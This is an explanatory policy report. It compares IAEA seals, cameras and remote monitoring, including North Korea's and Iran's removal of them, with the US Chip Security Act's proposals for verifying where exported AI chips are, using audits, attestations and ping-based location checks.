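Richter notes that under the agreement for the European Union's non-nuclear-weapon states, the IAEA may install its own surveillance equipment if the parties have agreed to it and specified it in the Subsidiary Arrangements, the detailed documents that accompany a safeguards agreement. The state therefore knows about each camera before it is installed. Surveillance also depends on continued cooperation, which Iran withdrew when it removed IAEA cameras.

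The Model Additional Protocol, the standard text for agreements that give the IAEA wider access, requires the agency to protect commercial, technological and industrial secrets. Under an IAEA policy on remote monitoring, states also have the right to know what kind of information leaves the plant and to have it encrypted in transit. The state may specify how strong the protection must be. If it does not, the IAEA applies a minimum standard suitable for ordinary commercial secrets.

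An instrument can also be designed to produce less information. The older enrichment monitor gives inspectors only a yes-or-no answer on whether the plant is making highly enriched uranium. This reveals less about the plant than a continuous record of its enrichment levels, but it also gives inspectors less evidence to examine if something looks odd.

Encryption prevents the host from reading what the instrument sends, so the host has to rely on the agreed description of the data unless the IAEA shares a copy. Sharing the data can reassure the host that the camera sends only what it is supposed to, but the IAEA has to weigh that benefit against its ability to draw independent conclusions.

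### Numbers, gaps and failures

The IAEA used 1,133 video cameras in 2009. According to Fournier, by 2016 it had more than 1,400, as well as about 160 unattended monitoring systems with 700 detectors and sensors in over 40 countries. Only 140 surveillance systems and 93 unattended radiation monitors sent their data to Vienna in 2010, though the IAEA thought the number might double within five years. A remote connection cost about as much per month as household internet service, but the agency still required a cost–benefit analysis for each proposal because the savings in inspections might not justify a connection at some light-water reactors.

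Remote monitoring has since spread. In 2024–25 the IAEA approved its routine use at light-water reactors in the United Arab Emirates. In Ukraine, where the war has restricted inspectors' access, unattended equipment has helped maintain continuity of knowledge. Three Ukrainian power plants have resumed shipping spent fuel to a central store at Chornobyl, after shipments stopped in 2022. The IAEA monitors the store with unattended equipment that transmits its data.

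Equipment still fails, and if a camera stops for six hours in a hall where moving a cask takes 30 minutes, someone could have moved several. The state-of-health data help to establish when the gap began and whether a power cut, a fault or tampering caused it. The inspector can then check other devices that covered the same material, such as another camera, a seal or a radiation detector at the exit. If their records are complete and show no movement, they may be enough to preserve continuity of knowledge.

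If a camera failure leaves a gap in surveillance, inspectors have to verify the material again. For spent fuel in a pond, they can use a viewer that detects the fuel's faint blue glow in the water, which distinguishes an irradiated assembly from a dummy. The IAEA recently authorised a partly autonomous robot for this work, which saves time and reduces staff exposure to radiation. Fuel in a welded silo is much harder to check again, so a gap there could cost far more than the camera that caused it.

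## North Korea and Iran: what happened when monitoring was removed

The IAEA can keep its seals and cameras in place only as long as the host state allows it. North Korea had them removed from its nuclear complex at Yongbyon in 2002, 2008 and 2009. Iran removed 27 cameras in 2022. It has not let inspectors return to the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States damaged by bombing in June 2025.

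### Yongbyon in December 2002

In 1994 North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plants at Yongbyon in exchange for oil and new reactors that were harder to use for weapons. The frozen plants included a small reactor with a spent-fuel pond, a fuel-rod plant, and a reprocessing plant that could separate plutonium from used rods. About 8,000 used rods lay in canisters in the pond. The Los Angeles Times (2002) reported that two IAEA inspectors lived at the site and watched the canisters by camera around the clock. Experts told the newspaper that North Korea could turn the rods into weapons-grade plutonium within weeks.

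On 12 December 2002 North Korea told the IAEA that it would restart the plants and asked the agency to remove its seals and cameras. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's director general, replied the same day. According to the IAEA's report to its Board, he warned that removing the equipment unilaterally "would not be in compliance with the requirements of the safeguards agreement" and proposed an urgent meeting of technical experts. The safeguards agreement required North Korea to let the IAEA monitor the plants, but not to keep them closed. In a later message, which the United Nations published as *Atomic Energy Agency Responds to Request to Remove Inspectors*, ElBaradei asked for inspectors to be present while North Korea loaded the reactor and ran the reprocessing plant.

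On 21 December, before the meeting, North Korea cut most of the seals at the reactor and interfered with the cameras there (IAEA 2002). The next day it removed the seals from the spent-fuel pond. By 24 December it had done the same at the other two plants, bringing the total to three facilities (IAEA 2002).

IAEA inspectors saw the North Korean authorities cover the cameras and turn them to the wall, according to an IAEA article by Yousry Abushady, who headed the unit responsible for North Korea. The inspectors took home the broken seals and the tapes and memory cards from all 15 cameras. The recordings could show events only up to the moment when each camera lost its view. North Korea also told the inspectors to leave, and they arranged to go on 31 December.

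An IAEA spokesman told the Associated Press that the agency could not monitor North Korea's inventories without its equipment, and so could not give assurances that the country was not making material for weapons (*N. Korea moves to restart its nuke program*, Southeast Missourian).

The United States, Japan and South Korea urged North Korea to keep the freeze, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported. North Korea's state news agency said the country needed the plants for electricity. On 6 January 2003 ElBaradei told the IAEA's Board that North Korea had "shown complete defiance", according to the US government news service USINFO (2003). Four days later North Korea declared it was no longer bound by the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

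The Board reported the case to the UN Security Council in February. But the Council imposed binding sanctions only after North Korea tested nuclear weapons in 2006 and 2009 (International Peace Institute, 2010). The first test took place almost four years after North Korea cut the seals.

### The return to Yongbyon and the second expulsion

Inspectors returned to Yongbyon in 2007, after six-party talks between North and South Korea, the United States, China, Japan and Russia. Before they arrived, a South Korean official told Daily NK, a Seoul news site, that he expected them to install about 20 cameras. The new seals could secure only what was there in 2007. Nobody from the IAEA had watched the 8,000 rods for four and a half years, so inspectors could not tell from the seals how much plutonium North Korea had separated from the rods in that time.

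The monitoring then became part of the negotiations. In September 2008 North Korea complained that the United States had not begun to take it off a list of state sponsors of terrorism. On 24 September it had the seals and cameras removed, barred inspectors from the site, and announced that it would restart the reprocessing plant within a week, according to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea) Historical Chronology* (2008). The United States took North Korea off the list in October, and the inspectors resumed their work.

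That arrangement lasted about six months. In April 2009, after the Security Council condemned a North Korean rocket launch, North Korea ended its cooperation and the inspectors left again. Photographs in the IAEA's *April 2009* (2009) show broken metal seals that the inspectors brought back. North Korea said it would never return to the talks. The other five governments said they remained committed to them, according to the *Chronology of U.S.-North Korean Nuclear and Missile Diplomacy*. North Korea conducted its second nuclear test in May.

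### Iran's cameras and the centrifuge count

Under the JCPOA, a 2015 agreement with six world powers, Iran accepted more monitoring than its safeguards agreement required. The IAEA put cameras in the workshops where Iran made centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Ordinary accountancy tracks nuclear material, so it does not cover these workshops, which hold none.

The United States left the agreement in 2018, and on 23 February 2021 Iran stopped carrying out its nuclear commitments under it. The cameras kept recording, and Iran let the IAEA service them every three months, but the recordings stayed in Iran under seal, according to the IAEA (2022). The agency might still be able to fill the gap later if Iran released them. In June 2021, however, an incident at a centrifuge workshop at Karaj damaged some of the equipment and destroyed data that could not be recovered. The International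 Crisis Group quotes the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, telling the Board that the agency's confidence in maintaining continuity of knowledge had "significantly further declined".

On 8 June 2022, 30 of the Board's 35 members voted to censure Iran for failing to explain nuclear material found at three undeclared sites. The next day Grossi announced that Iran was removing 27 cameras (Los Angeles Times, *Iran is removing 27 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites, U.N. says*, 2022). About 40 others remained because Iran's safeguards agreement covered them.

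Grossi said that the IAEA would need its equipment back within three or four weeks. According to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*, he said that the removal did not make it impossible to reconstruct the record but came "very, very close to that". He also warned that Iran could now make centrifuges and move them to unknown places. USIP's *JCPOA Faces "Fatal Blow"* quotes him as saying, "When we lose this, then it's anybody's guess." The deadline passed without an agreement.

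A lost centrifuge count is hard to rebuild because the IAEA has no independent total to check it against. Suppose the cameras had shown 1,000 machines when they stopped recording. Two years later, inspectors return and find 3,000, and the workshop's records show that it made 2,000 in between. These figures agree, but they would also agree if the workshop had made 2,500 and sent 500 to a hidden plant, and someone had altered the records to match. The inspectors could look for clues in purchases of raw material or interview the staff, but they could not recover an independent record of production, because none was made.

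The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), a report to the Board dated 4 June, states that the agency "cannot provide any information on Iran's current inventory of centrifuges" because it has lacked access to the workshops since February 2021.

### The strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, again over undeclared material and activities. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. The IAEA planned to inspect it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that morning. The United States joined the attacks on 22 June, and they ended two days later.

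The IAEA stopped its field work for safety reasons, with Iran's agreement, and had withdrawn all its inspectors by the end of June. The strikes therefore caused the first break in the record, but Iran prolonged it. Its president signed a law suspending cooperation on 2 July, and the IAEA had received no accounting reports from the country since 13 June, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

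The IAEA is most worried about 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, which would contain up to about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA had verified 432.9 kg and estimated the rest from operating records. On 30 July it reminded Iran that the monthly check was overdue. By mid-November 2026 it had been waiting 17 months for the check.

Cooperation recovered for a while in 2025. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on inspection procedures in Cairo on 9 September. In November, Grossi told the Board that inspectors had visited almost all the undamaged facilities in Tehran, as the Iranian news agency IMNA reported in *IAEA Confirms Resumption of Nuclear Inspections in Iran*. On 20 November the Board passed a resolution asking for regular reports on Iran's uranium and centrifuges. The same day, Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated.

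The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. On 17 June, the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum under which Iran would dilute its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision as part of a final agreement. Three weeks later, President Trump declared the memorandum over, according to a Persian version of the IAEA's November report that the Iranian news site Tabnak (2026) published.

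The stalemate continued into the last weeks of the year. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the IAEA inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the quarter before the Board's November meeting. The United States, Britain, France and Germany told the Board that "for a year and a half, the Agency has lost continuity of knowledge" of Iran's highly enriched uranium.

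Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not go ahead while the American president was threatening further attacks, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Its ambassador said that holding Iran responsible meant blaming the victim, according to state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). The argument has some merit, since a country under attack has a reason to keep the location of its uranium secret even if it has diverted none. The IAEA answers that the safeguards agreement remains in force and that Iran cannot suspend it under any circumstances.

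The three gaps in Iran differ in what it would take to close them.

| What the IAEA lost | When | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Sight of recordings from the centrifuge workshops | February 2021 | The recordings stored in Iran, apart from those lost at Karaj |
| The recordings themselves | June 2022 | Production records and a count of the machines, neither of which would reveal a hidden stock |
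| Track of uranium at the bombed sites | June 2025 | Access to the material and a new measurement |

Uranium can at least be measured again, but the bombing has made the result harder to interpret. If inspectors found 350 kg of the most highly enriched material, the missing 91 kg could contain more than two significant quantities. Inspectors could not tell from the measurement alone whether the missing material was under rubble or in a secret store.

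### Open removal and covert defeat

When a state cuts a seal in front of an inspector, the IAEA knows at once what happened and who did it, though not why. North Korea gave nine days' notice. It said it wanted electricity, and the removal of monitoring in 2008 was partly a bargaining move. The agency does not need to know the motive to report that it can no longer give assurances.

Secretly defeating seals and cameras would be more dangerous in one respect than openly removing them. If a state replaced a seal with a perfect counterfeit, the IAEA would keep vouching for material that was no longer there, and it might not find out until the next inspection, if ever. Nothing in the IAEA's accounts suggests that North Korea or Iran secretly defeated the seals and cameras in these episodes. That is mildly encouraging, but the IAEA could not have reported a forgery it did not detect.

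A state can also avoid the seals and cameras by working somewhere else. In January 2003 North Korea had still not answered the IAEA's questions about an alleged enrichment programme, which no camera at Yongbyon could have recorded. In Iran, the IAEA spent years investigating uranium traces at undeclared sites, and it has never seen the new plant at Isfahan. A confidential IAEA report of November 2026 states that the agency does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

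### What the IAEA can still learn

After losing its seals and cameras, the IAEA still has its last accounts of nuclear material. For Iran, it combined the state's declarations up to 12 June 2025 with its own earlier checks and the plants' operating records, and estimated that there were 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium just before the strikes. The estimate gives inspectors a total to look for if they return, but not the uranium's current location.

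Inspections continue where Iran permits them. The IAEA checks the fuel and the plant's design at Bushehr every quarter, but the reactor runs on Russian uranium enriched to about 4.5 per cent, so these checks do not help to find Iran's 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent.

The IAEA also buys commercial satellite images and compares them with what the state reports. Iran reported an attack on its heavy water plant at Khondab on 27 March 2026, and images from two days later showed severe damage, consistent with the report. In February the agency had seen vehicles going regularly to and from the entrance of the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored its most highly enriched uranium. The images could not show what the vehicles carried, so the IAEA asked to inspect the tunnels. Iran refused, saying they had been illegally attacked. It said the same of the new enrichment plant, but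 the IAEA could not check that claim against images because it did not know where the plant was.

Other governments can pass on intelligence, and such reports had raised the question of enrichment in North Korea. This intelligence may be wrong or selective, especially when it comes from a government in conflict with the state it describes. In November 2026, Iran complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and asked the IAEA to keep its own information confidential. Inspectors can use intelligence to decide where to go, but they still need permission to enter.

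Without access, the IAEA cannot draw a conclusion from these sources. In January 2026 the agency warned Iran that it would not be able to conclude that no declared material had been diverted. The warning was not a finding that Iran had diverted any.

### Whether the monitoring worked

The standard safeguards agreement sets two aims: to detect diversion in time, and to deter it through the risk of early detection. By the first aim, C/S arguably succeeded in North Korea. The IAEA raised the alarm on the day North Korea cut the first seals, within the three-month timeliness goal for irradiated fuel, and the Board met 16 days later. The rods had also stayed in their canisters for the eight years of the freeze, and the seals and cameras gave other governments grounds to believe that they had. On this view, seals are a means of warning, and what diplomats did after the warning does not count against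 them.

The argument that monitoring failed rests on its second aim, deterrence. North Korea cut the seals knowing that the IAEA would see it, then built and tested a bomb. In 2008 it removed the seals again and got what it had asked for within weeks. Detection does little to deter a state that expects a weak response, or one it will gain from.

Iran's case supports the same criticism. In 2022 the IAEA gave governments three or four weeks to save the centrifuge record, and they failed. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025 but took almost 15 months to report it to the Security Council, voting to do so on 9 September 2026 by 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and either can veto sanctions in the Council. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over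 nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

Monitoring has a good record of detection but a poor record of deterrence, and better seals or cameras would probably not have improved deterrence. The strikes on Iran were a far more forceful response than any resolution, and they destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. As a result of the strikes, the IAEA also no longer knew where the enriched uranium was.

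## The US Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act is a bill that would require some way to check whether exported AI chips have gone to China or another forbidden destination. The US Department of Commerce would write the detailed rules and could accept on-site audits, written statements from a trusted company, or location checks over a network. In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to put the bill into the annual defence authorisation act, but neither chamber had yet voted on the combined text.

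### How the bill changed

Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025 as S. 1705. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, backed a matching House bill, H.R. 3447. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls, had very limited resources for following smuggled chips through many countries and companies, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Reuters reported that the technology to locate a chip already existed, though few used it. Two of its sources said Google tracked the chips in its own data centres.

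The original bill gave Commerce 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip before export. A proposed replacement from July 2025, the US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), extended the deadline to a year and named on-site audits and company certificates as acceptable methods. The original bill also would have required Commerce to study how to verify what a chip was computing and how to alter illegally acquired chips. The latest House text, from June 2026, omits both subjects.

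The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved another version by 42 votes to none on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page *Chip Security Act*. This version combined location verification with a study of other safeguards and a requirement that chip makers report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Huizenga credited technical help from the Trump administration and comments from industry.

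In June, Huizenga filed a longer text as an amendment to the House defence bill. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two. The Senate version contained the Chip Security Act, according to *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026).

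Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose consent the negotiators needed. He gave it on 3 December, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, which Bloomberg published the next day. Her unnamed sources said that the Act and two related bills had undergone "minimal changes". The negotiators had not yet released the final wording, and even changing "may" to "shall" could make an optional rule compulsory. Congress has passed a defence act every year for half a century. If it failed to pass one before the new Congress met on 3 January 2027, the sponsors would have to reintroduce the Chip Security Act.

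### Provisions of the June 2026 text

This section describes the provisions in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), and the final act may differ. They apply to export-controlled chips and computers for data centres, but not to ordinary processors, network switches or anything inside the United States. The Commerce Department must require a "chip security mechanism" that can be used to verify reliably whether a product has gone illegally to a "destination of concern". Destinations of concern are countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, and any others that the department adds.

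The amendment lists three mechanisms. Commerce may also approve others, or combinations, that can show "with significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern.

| Mechanism | Who supplies the evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site audit or inventory | An auditor at the data centre | Which chips are there that day | No evidence between visits |
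| Written attestation | A US company, its subsidiary, or another body that Commerce considers reliable | That the signatory accounts for all the chips | Depends on the signatory's honesty and records |
| Ping-based location check | The chip and a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place | Roughly how far away the chip was when it replied | A missing reply can have innocent causes |

A US company can use written attestations only if it keeps continuous and secure control of the chips. Commerce may set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, it could accept written attestations from an American cloud company with its own data centre in Norway, and require both audits and location checks from a new customer in Southeast Asia. The agreed bill seems to still allow a choice of methods, since Eastland's summary of it refers to "a location tracking or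 inventory monitoring mechanism".

The next table gives the main deadlines. Its last column assumes, for illustration, that the president signs the act on 31 December 2026.

| Time after enactment | What Commerce must do | Illustrative date |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | Report to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose | 29 July 2027 |
| 270 days | Publish proposed rules | 27 September 2027 |
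| 1 year | Issue the final rule | 31 December 2027 |
| 2 years, then every year for three years | Study improvements and report on them | From 31 December 2028 |

The later studies must cover ways to prevent tampering, their costs, their effect on the chip's performance, and any new security weaknesses they might introduce. Commerce must also estimate the cost of defeating the protections on a large scale. It may then make improvements compulsory within two years of completing a study. On the illustrative dates, the first stronger protections might not become compulsory until the end of 2030.

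The June amendment lets Commerce decide whether to require reporting, which earlier versions made mandatory, but it broadens what can trigger a report. The July 2025 draft obliged licence holders to report promptly if they obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user, or had been tampered with. If Commerce does require reporting under the amendment, the duty can apply whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern, including when there is evidence of tampering. Companies would first get a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. A gap in the record would require an explanation even with no evidence that a chip had gone missing, much as it does when an IAEA camera fails.

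Commerce may also keep a record of each chip's location and current user, and require companies to supply the information. This would resemble the accounts of nuclear material that states must submit to the IAEA, except that Commerce can decide whether to keep the record at all. Without such a record, an auditor would have to trust the data centre's own list of the chips it should have.

Commerce can waive the requirements only after concluding that they place an undue burden on American competitiveness, that they are inconsistent with national security, and that its other export-control powers have not dealt adequately with competition from foreign chips. It must give Congress a detailed quantitative justification and 30 days' notice, up from seven days in the July 2025 draft.

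### A duty to detect diversion

The amendment does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, which would disable a chip remotely, or geofencing, which would stop it from working outside an approved area. It also does not direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. These clauses limit what the Act orders, but they do not forbid chip makers from adding such features or reduce Commerce's other export-control powers.

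The required mechanism is therefore tamper-indicating at most, in the terms used for seals. A smuggled chip could keep running at full speed in China after missing every location check. American officials could stop further sales to the buyer or prosecute people within their reach, but they would have no obvious way to get the chip back. A smuggler who set up a shell company for a single purchase might not care about being barred from future purchases.

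The IAEA faces a similar problem when governments do not act on its warnings, but it has a right of access. American law cannot give US officials the right to enter a data centre in Malaysia, so the seller has to secure access by contract. Nvidia already requires buyers of its high-end servers to certify how and where they use the servers and to take part in inspections, according to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have*.

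The duty is also narrower than the IAEA's definition of diversion, which covers unauthorised purposes as well as places. If a Malaysian company passed its chips to an unapproved neighbour, the mechanism could still correctly confirm that they had not gone to China. It would also do so if a Chinese company rented the chips over the internet. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that lawmakers have addressed rented computing power in separate proposals, including the Remote Access Security Act.

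The rule also leaves a gap for chips already abroad, because it applies only when somebody exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. A chip sold in 2025 that stayed with its original owner would need no mechanism. If the owner later smuggled it to China, that would be an illegal re-export, but the chip might have nothing on it to show that it had moved.

### How many chips an auditor must check

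An auditor can detect a large diversion by checking a small random sample. Suppose the records list *N* chips at a data centre, but *d* of them are missing. The auditor picks *n* entries at random and asks to see those chips. The chance that the sample leaves out any particular missing chip is 1 − *n*/*N*, so the chance that it leaves out all *d* of them is roughly (1 − *n*/*N*)^*d*. If *b* is the chance of missing the diversion that the auditor is willing to accept, the sample size is:

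n = N(1 − b^(1/d))

Suppose 100 of 10,000 chips are missing and *b* is 5 per cent. The hundredth root of 0.05 is about 0.9705, so the auditor must check 10,000 × (1 − 0.9705), or about 295 chips. The results for other cases with the same 5 per cent chance of failure are as follows.

| Chips on the list | Chips missing | Chips to check |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 9,500 |
| 10,000 | 10 | About 2,590 |
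| 10,000 | 100 | About 295 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | About 30 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | About 300 |

The number of chips an auditor needs to check depends more on the share that are missing than on the size of the data centre. A smuggler can exploit this by taking ten chips from each of ten sites rather than 100 from one. An auditor who checked 295 chips at one of these sites would have only about a one-in-four chance of finding any missing. To restore the 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, the auditor would have to check 295 chips at each of the ten sites.

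In nuclear safeguards, the significant quantity helps to set *d*. If each can in a store holds 2 kg of plutonium, four cans hold the significant quantity of 8 kg, so an auditor can plan to detect the loss of four. For chips, Commerce would have to choose both *d* and *b*. It would also have to decide how often to repeat the audit, since the amendment requires only that audits be "periodic".

The sample size also depends on whether the auditor checks chips or servers. If the 10,000 chips were in servers of eight, there would be 1,250 servers, and a smuggler who took whole servers would need 13 to get at least 100 chips. The formula then gives a sample of about 257 servers, or one in five. Checking them is still far less work than a full count, but it means examining many more machines than one might expect from the sample of 295 chips.

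The formula assumes the auditor always recognises a missing chip. If the auditor recognised a substitute only half the time, the sample would have to double to about 590. No sample would be large enough if the substitutes were perfect or the auditor was helping the smuggler. Recent prosecutions have involved both problems. According to a March letter from Senator Cotton's office (2026), smugglers allegedly built dummy servers and used hair dryers to move the labels from the real machines onto them. GZERO Media reports that local salespeople, who have an incentive to sell, often do the checks, and that prosecutors have accused some inspectors of conspiring with smugglers.

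To avoid relying on labels, the auditor could have each sampled chip sign a new random number with its device key. A dummy server could not produce the signature itself, but it might relay the request over the internet to the real chip in another country and display the answer. To prevent this, the auditor would need to connect directly to the machine with its network cables unplugged, or time the reply precisely. The auditor should also work for someone other than the seller, but the amendment does not specify who must carry out the audits.

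### Seals on server racks

An audit establishes where the chips were on one day. The smuggler who shipped 2,400 chips out of a Malaysian data centre after an inspection might well have passed a full count. A seal could help keep an audit's result valid until the next audit. The auditor would check the chips in a rack (the metal frame that holds the servers), then close the rack and seal its doors and panels. If the seal and the rack were intact at the next visit, the earlier count would still be valid, and the auditor could spend the time on other racks.

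The amendment does not list seals, but it allows physical security mechanisms and combinations of methods, so Commerce could accept seals together with audits. The seals would probably be affordable. Even the most expensive IAEA electronic seals cost no more than a few thousand dollars, while GZERO Media describes a Taiwanese case involving 74 servers worth roughly $40 million, or about $540,000 each.

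However, a server rack is a much worse container than a drum of plutonium oxide. It needs openings for air or cooling pipes, power and data cables, and its side panels often come off with a screwdriver. An auditor would have to seal every removable panel or fit a purpose-built cage. Unless the seal could report remotely, it would not alert anyone if somebody removed the whole rack the day after the audit. Unlike plutonium in a sealed drum, chips in a sealed rack can also keep working for anyone with a network connection, and the seal would not show who was using them.

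Repairs would break many seals. Suppose a data centre has 300 racks of four servers, and technicians have to open one server in twenty during the three months between audits. If the faults are independent, the chance that a given rack stays closed is 0.95⁴, or about 81 per cent, so the auditor would find about 56 seals broken for innocent reasons. With 18 servers in each rack, about 60 per cent of the seals would be broken. Technicians might then treat broken seals as routine, which would help a smuggler.

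An electronic seal would partly solve this problem by recording when each rack was open, as the IAEA's seals do on doors that plant staff use. The auditor could compare these times with the repair log and recheck only the racks with unexplained openings. The log would have to identify the old and new chips in every replacement by their device keys. The data centre would also have to keep the old chip until somebody had verified it. Otherwise the owner could declare a working chip faulty, replace it under warranty and sell it.

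The bill's drafting shows some awareness of this risk. Under the July 2025 draft, an American company that wanted to rely on its own certificates had to keep secure control and operation of its chips. The June 2026 amendment extends this condition to disposal and to repairs that the company or its subsidiary performs or directly supervises. Other repairs seem to fall outside the condition.

### Whether the technology is ready

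The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposes the Act. In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), the association's president, John Neuffer, objected to "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" and argued that rushing to require complex and costly features could undermine global trust in American chips.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, replies that engineers have already built working prototypes on Nvidia's H100 chips, and that Nvidia has called software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop". It says that chips already send out data on their temperature and power consumption, and that software could add their location to this data. Trade associations had asked for proof that the technology works at a global scale before Congress required it. The group calls this a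 catch-22, because nobody can prove the technology works at that scale without deploying it.

Both sides have a point. A prototype shows that a location check works when the owner cooperates, but this is little evidence that it would work against an owner who wants to defeat it. The IAEA has an independent body look for weaknesses in every sealing system before authorising it. Under the June amendment, Commerce must consult security experts before writing the first rule, but the explicit study of how easily someone could defeat the mechanisms comes a year after that rule. Doing this study earlier would answer much of the objection without waiting for worldwide deployment.

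Neuffer's objection also applied more strongly to the original bill. The later text lets Commerce accept audits and written attestations, neither of which needs a new function on the chip, and limits the department to techniques that are feasible when the act becomes law. Auditors could still check a data centre that has no internet connection and so cannot respond to a location check. But these alternatives may be easier to evade. MIT Technology Review considered the ping-based method the hardest to circumvent, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), a Spanish-language article based on the magazine's report. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, had concluded in September that it was also the cheapest.

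According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Foster told the magazine that when he discussed the technical details privately with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". He added that they never put anything in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the account. Foster's account undercuts the claim of infeasibility, but it is weak evidence by itself because he is a sponsor of the bill. It is also unclear whether the representatives meant that they could locate the chips of honest customers or those of a determined smuggler.

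Nvidia's later actions fit the more modest reading. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require some overseas cloud providers to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying the identity and location of chips. The tool already covered more than 100,000 processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia also promised to check customers' sites after delivery. These steps make it hard to argue that large-scale chip tracking is infeasible, though how well the tool would withstand tampering is still unclear.

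The two sides also disagree about how much smuggling there is. Infobae reports that Nvidia described the known diversion as insignificant compared with China's existing computing capacity. The letter from Senator Cotton's office quotes Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, as fearing that the smuggling his staff catch is "just the tip of the iceberg". Figures for known cases cannot settle this because they exclude undetected smuggling. Regular random audits could give a better estimate, even if they recovered no chips.

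### Cybersecurity and stronger controls

A function that reports a chip's location could also give an intruder a way in. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) reports that Nvidia argued in August 2025 that "there is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor". Nvidia was mainly objecting to a kill switch, which the bill did not require. A signed reply to a location check need not give the verifier any control over the chip, but the software that produces the reply can contain mistakes. Customers may also worry about how much the replies reveal about their operations.

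The amendment partly addresses these worries. It does not direct Commerce to require anything that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity, though the word "meaningfully" was not in the July 2025 draft. When Commerce develops stronger protections, it must prioritize reducing risks to confidentiality and cybersecurity. Commerce could also let a customer with especially sensitive work use audits instead of network checks.

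Cotton and Huizenga concede in their letter that "no tool is foolproof". They argue that verification would let American companies sell with greater confidence and open new markets, and they asked Commerce to begin requiring technical safeguards before the bill became law. Six companies made a similar case to congressional leaders in June 2026, saying they expected faster export approvals and larger deals, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. The amendment makes this somewhat more plausible because it requires Commerce to report on whether it could relax export controls for chips with security mechanisms, though it does not require Commerce to relax them.

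According to Export Compliance Daily, some technology policy experts also objected that a location requirement could lead to more intrusive controls on chips. Foster's plans give this concern some support. Infobae reports that he intends to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require operators to have a licence to run advanced processors, and each processor to verify its licence before connecting.

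## Checking a chip's location by signal delay, and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

The ping-based check in the Chip Security Act relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. If a chip answers a message sent from Singapore within two milliseconds, it must be fairly close to Singapore, whatever location its owner has declared. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes this as more secure than satellite positioning. Satellite signals may not reach a chip inside a data centre, and researchers have faked them with about $200 of equipment.

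### How a location check works

The verifier first needs landmark servers in places it can vouch for. It can install its own or rent them from cloud companies. Each check then has five steps:

1. The computer that contains the chip opens an encrypted connection to a landmark server.
2. The landmark server sends a new random number and notes the time.
3. The chip signs the number with its device key, and the computer sends the signature back.
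4. The landmark server notes the arrival time and checks the signature against the manufacturer's public record.
5. It repeats the exchange several times and converts the shortest time into a maximum distance.

An unsigned proposal that builds on the IAPS paper and has the same title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, suggests taking about 20 measurements. The shortest reply time is the most informative because distance sets a minimum and network congestion can only add to it.

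Most AI chips cannot manage a network connection on their own, so an ordinary processor in the same computer passes the messages along. This processor must not have access to the chip's key, or it could answer without the chip. The timed reply must also include the chip's signature. If the landmark server first checked the chip's identity and then timed an ordinary ping, another machine closer to the landmark could answer the ping.

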